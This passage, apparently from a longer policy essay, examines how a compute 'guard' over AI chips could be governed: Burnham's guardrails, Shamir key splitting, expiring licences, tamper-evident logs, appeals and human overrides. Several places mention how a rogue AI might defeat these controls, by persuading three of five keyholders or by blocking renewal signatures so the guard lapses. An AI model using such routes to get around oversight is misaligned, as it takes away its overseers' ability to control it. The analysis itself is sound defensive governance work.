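On 30 November 2026 Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI systems. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four "guardrails". AI should do what people want, and people should be able to tell when it is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI should serve the public good and stay out of the hands of bad actors. Britain hopes to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI during its G20 presidency in 2027.

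Answering questions from a parliamentary committee, Andy Burnham read from a letter sent to him by Britain's AI Security Institute (transcript in Byrne 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). According to the letter, AI companies were using AI to build their next models, and this seemed to be speeding up development. The institute called it "highly uncertain" how far this would go, including whether AI could eventually build more capable AI without human involvement.

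Consensus-1 would violate the first guardrail, because people could not step in. A guard that its owner could switch off would comply. But the guardrail doesn't specify which humans should be in control, so a guard that only a dictator could switch off would also comply. Burnham also says that "elected governments serving the public" must shape AI's future, which comes closer to an answer but doesn't address what happens when those governments disagree.

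### Three keys out of five

Splitting a guard's master key among several people prevents any one of them from changing the guard's rules alone. In a *k* of *n* scheme, *n* people each hold a share, and any *k* of them can combine their shares to use the key. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a method for doing this in 1979.

To split the number 7 among five people so that any three can recover it, choose a curve that has a height of 7 at *x* = 0, such as

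*y* = 7 + 3*x* + 2*x*²

Each person then gets the height of the curve at one point from *x* = 1 to *x* = 5. The shares are 12, 21, 34, 51 and 72. Three points determine a curve of this kind, so any three people can calculate its height at zero. The first three would calculate 3 × 12 − 3 × 21 + 34 = 7. Infinitely many such curves pass through any two points, so two people can't tell which is right. Real systems use enormous numbers and keep only the remainder after dividing by a large prime, so that two shares reveal nothing about the secret.

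Whoever combined the key's shares could keep a copy of the full key and act alone from then on. Newer methods avoid this by having each person produce part of a signature, so the full key never exists in one place.

Requiring three of the five keyholders to act together is a compromise between the risk of abuse and the risk of deadlock. Suppose each holder has a 10% chance of being willing to abuse the key, and a separate 10% chance of being unavailable when the others need to act.

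| Shares needed | Chance that enough holders would abuse the key | Chance that too few are available |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

These figures assume that the holders act independently. If there were also a 2% chance that one government could force all five to cooperate, the risk of abuse under the three-of-five rule would rise from 0.9% to 2.8%. The holders should therefore live in different countries, work for different employers, and use devices from different manufacturers. A manufacturer that supplied three of the devices could build a flaw into them. An AI that advised all five holders might get around the rule by persuading three of them, without breaking into any device.

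China would have little reason to accept such a scheme if it held one share out of five and allies of the United States held the other four, because it could neither act alone nor block the others. The scheme could instead require signatures from both China and the United States, much as the MIRI agreement requires both countries' inspectors to approve larger training runs. Either country could then block any change, including the removal of a guard that was being abused.

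### Licences that expire

An expiry date can increase or limit the holder's power, depending on what expires. If a chip's licence expires, as in Petrie's off-switch, the holder can punish the chip's owner simply by not renewing the licence. If the guard's own authority expires, control of the chip returns to its owner unless the holder persuades the other key-holders to renew that authority.

Only authority that expires unless renewed protects against entrenchment. If three of five key-holders had to sign a renewal every 90 days, any three could end the guard's authority by refusing. But a rogue AI could also remove the guard by preventing three of them from signing before the deadline. The owner would then need a simpler safeguard to take over, such as a list of approved software.

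The manufacturer could defeat the expiry date with new firmware that ignored it. Someone with control of the machine might also set its clock back, unless the chip counted operations instead of days. The most likely failure is probably that the key-holders would renew the guard out of habit. An American national emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it, but presidents have renewed the one Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in November 1979 every year for more than four decades.

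### Public logs and appeals

A public log would record every refusal and every change to the guard's rules. Each entry could include a hash of the one before it, so nobody could alter an old entry without changing every later one. Web browsers already rely on a similar system. In 2011 an attacker broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch company that vouched for the identity of websites, and issued a false certificate for Google. Someone used it to spy on people in Iran. Google then developed public logs of website certificates, which let website owners look for ones they never requested.

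Whoever controls the guard could still try to leave out an embarrassing refusal or show different versions of the log to different people. If the guard gave each refused user a signed receipt, the user could check that the refusal was in the log. Several outside organisations could also keep copies of the log's latest hash and compare them.

Secret favours are harder to catch because, if the holder approved a dangerous training run for an ally and left it out of the log, the ally would have no reason to complain. Inspectors would have to find the gap by comparing the logged jobs with the total work the chips had done. Companies would want to keep their research private, so the public log could be limited to hashes and broad categories, with the details available to inspectors.

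A log is of little use to someone wrongly refused unless they can appeal. The holder could defeat an appeal by dragging it out. At $3 per chip-hour, a company with 160,000 idle chips would lose $11.5 million a day, or about $346 million over a 30-day appeal, and many companies would settle on the holder's terms well before then. An appeal panel would need a short deadline and the power to approve the job directly. Its members should not depend on the holder for their appointments, salaries or information. Independent information may be the hardest of these to secure, because the holder could refuse to explain a decision by saying that the explanation would help a rogue AI evade the guard.

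### A human override

An override lets people switch the guard off without the cooperation of the guard or its holder. If the guard is in the scheduler or the provisioning image, the machine's owner already has an override, because an administrator can reinstall the machine without the guard. If the guard is in the firmware, an override exists only if the manufacturer builds one in. Seizing the data centre wouldn't help a court or a government if the chips couldn't run without the holder's licence.

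A two-person switch inside the building, with a record of every use, would make the override harder for a thief to use. The switch could also hand the machine over to the short list of approved software, so that a thief who reached it couldn't immediately start a rogue training run. But the owner could still use the override to train a dangerous model, so a guard that has to restrain the owner can't include an override the owner controls. Someone else would have to control the switch, and owners would again depend on that person's good faith.

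The holder could discourage others from using a working override by making the guard too useful to turn off. If the guard also scheduled jobs, repaired faults and defended the network, switching it off might stop the business for days. A government that relied on the holder's AI to run its services could face similar disruption.

Regular tests would help keep the override usable. Every few months, the owner could switch the guard off at one site for a day, with the network cables unplugged, and check that routine work continued under the simpler safeguards. For a worldwide guard, the tests would have to rotate among countries and manufacturers, because a switch that works on one company's chips may not work on another's.
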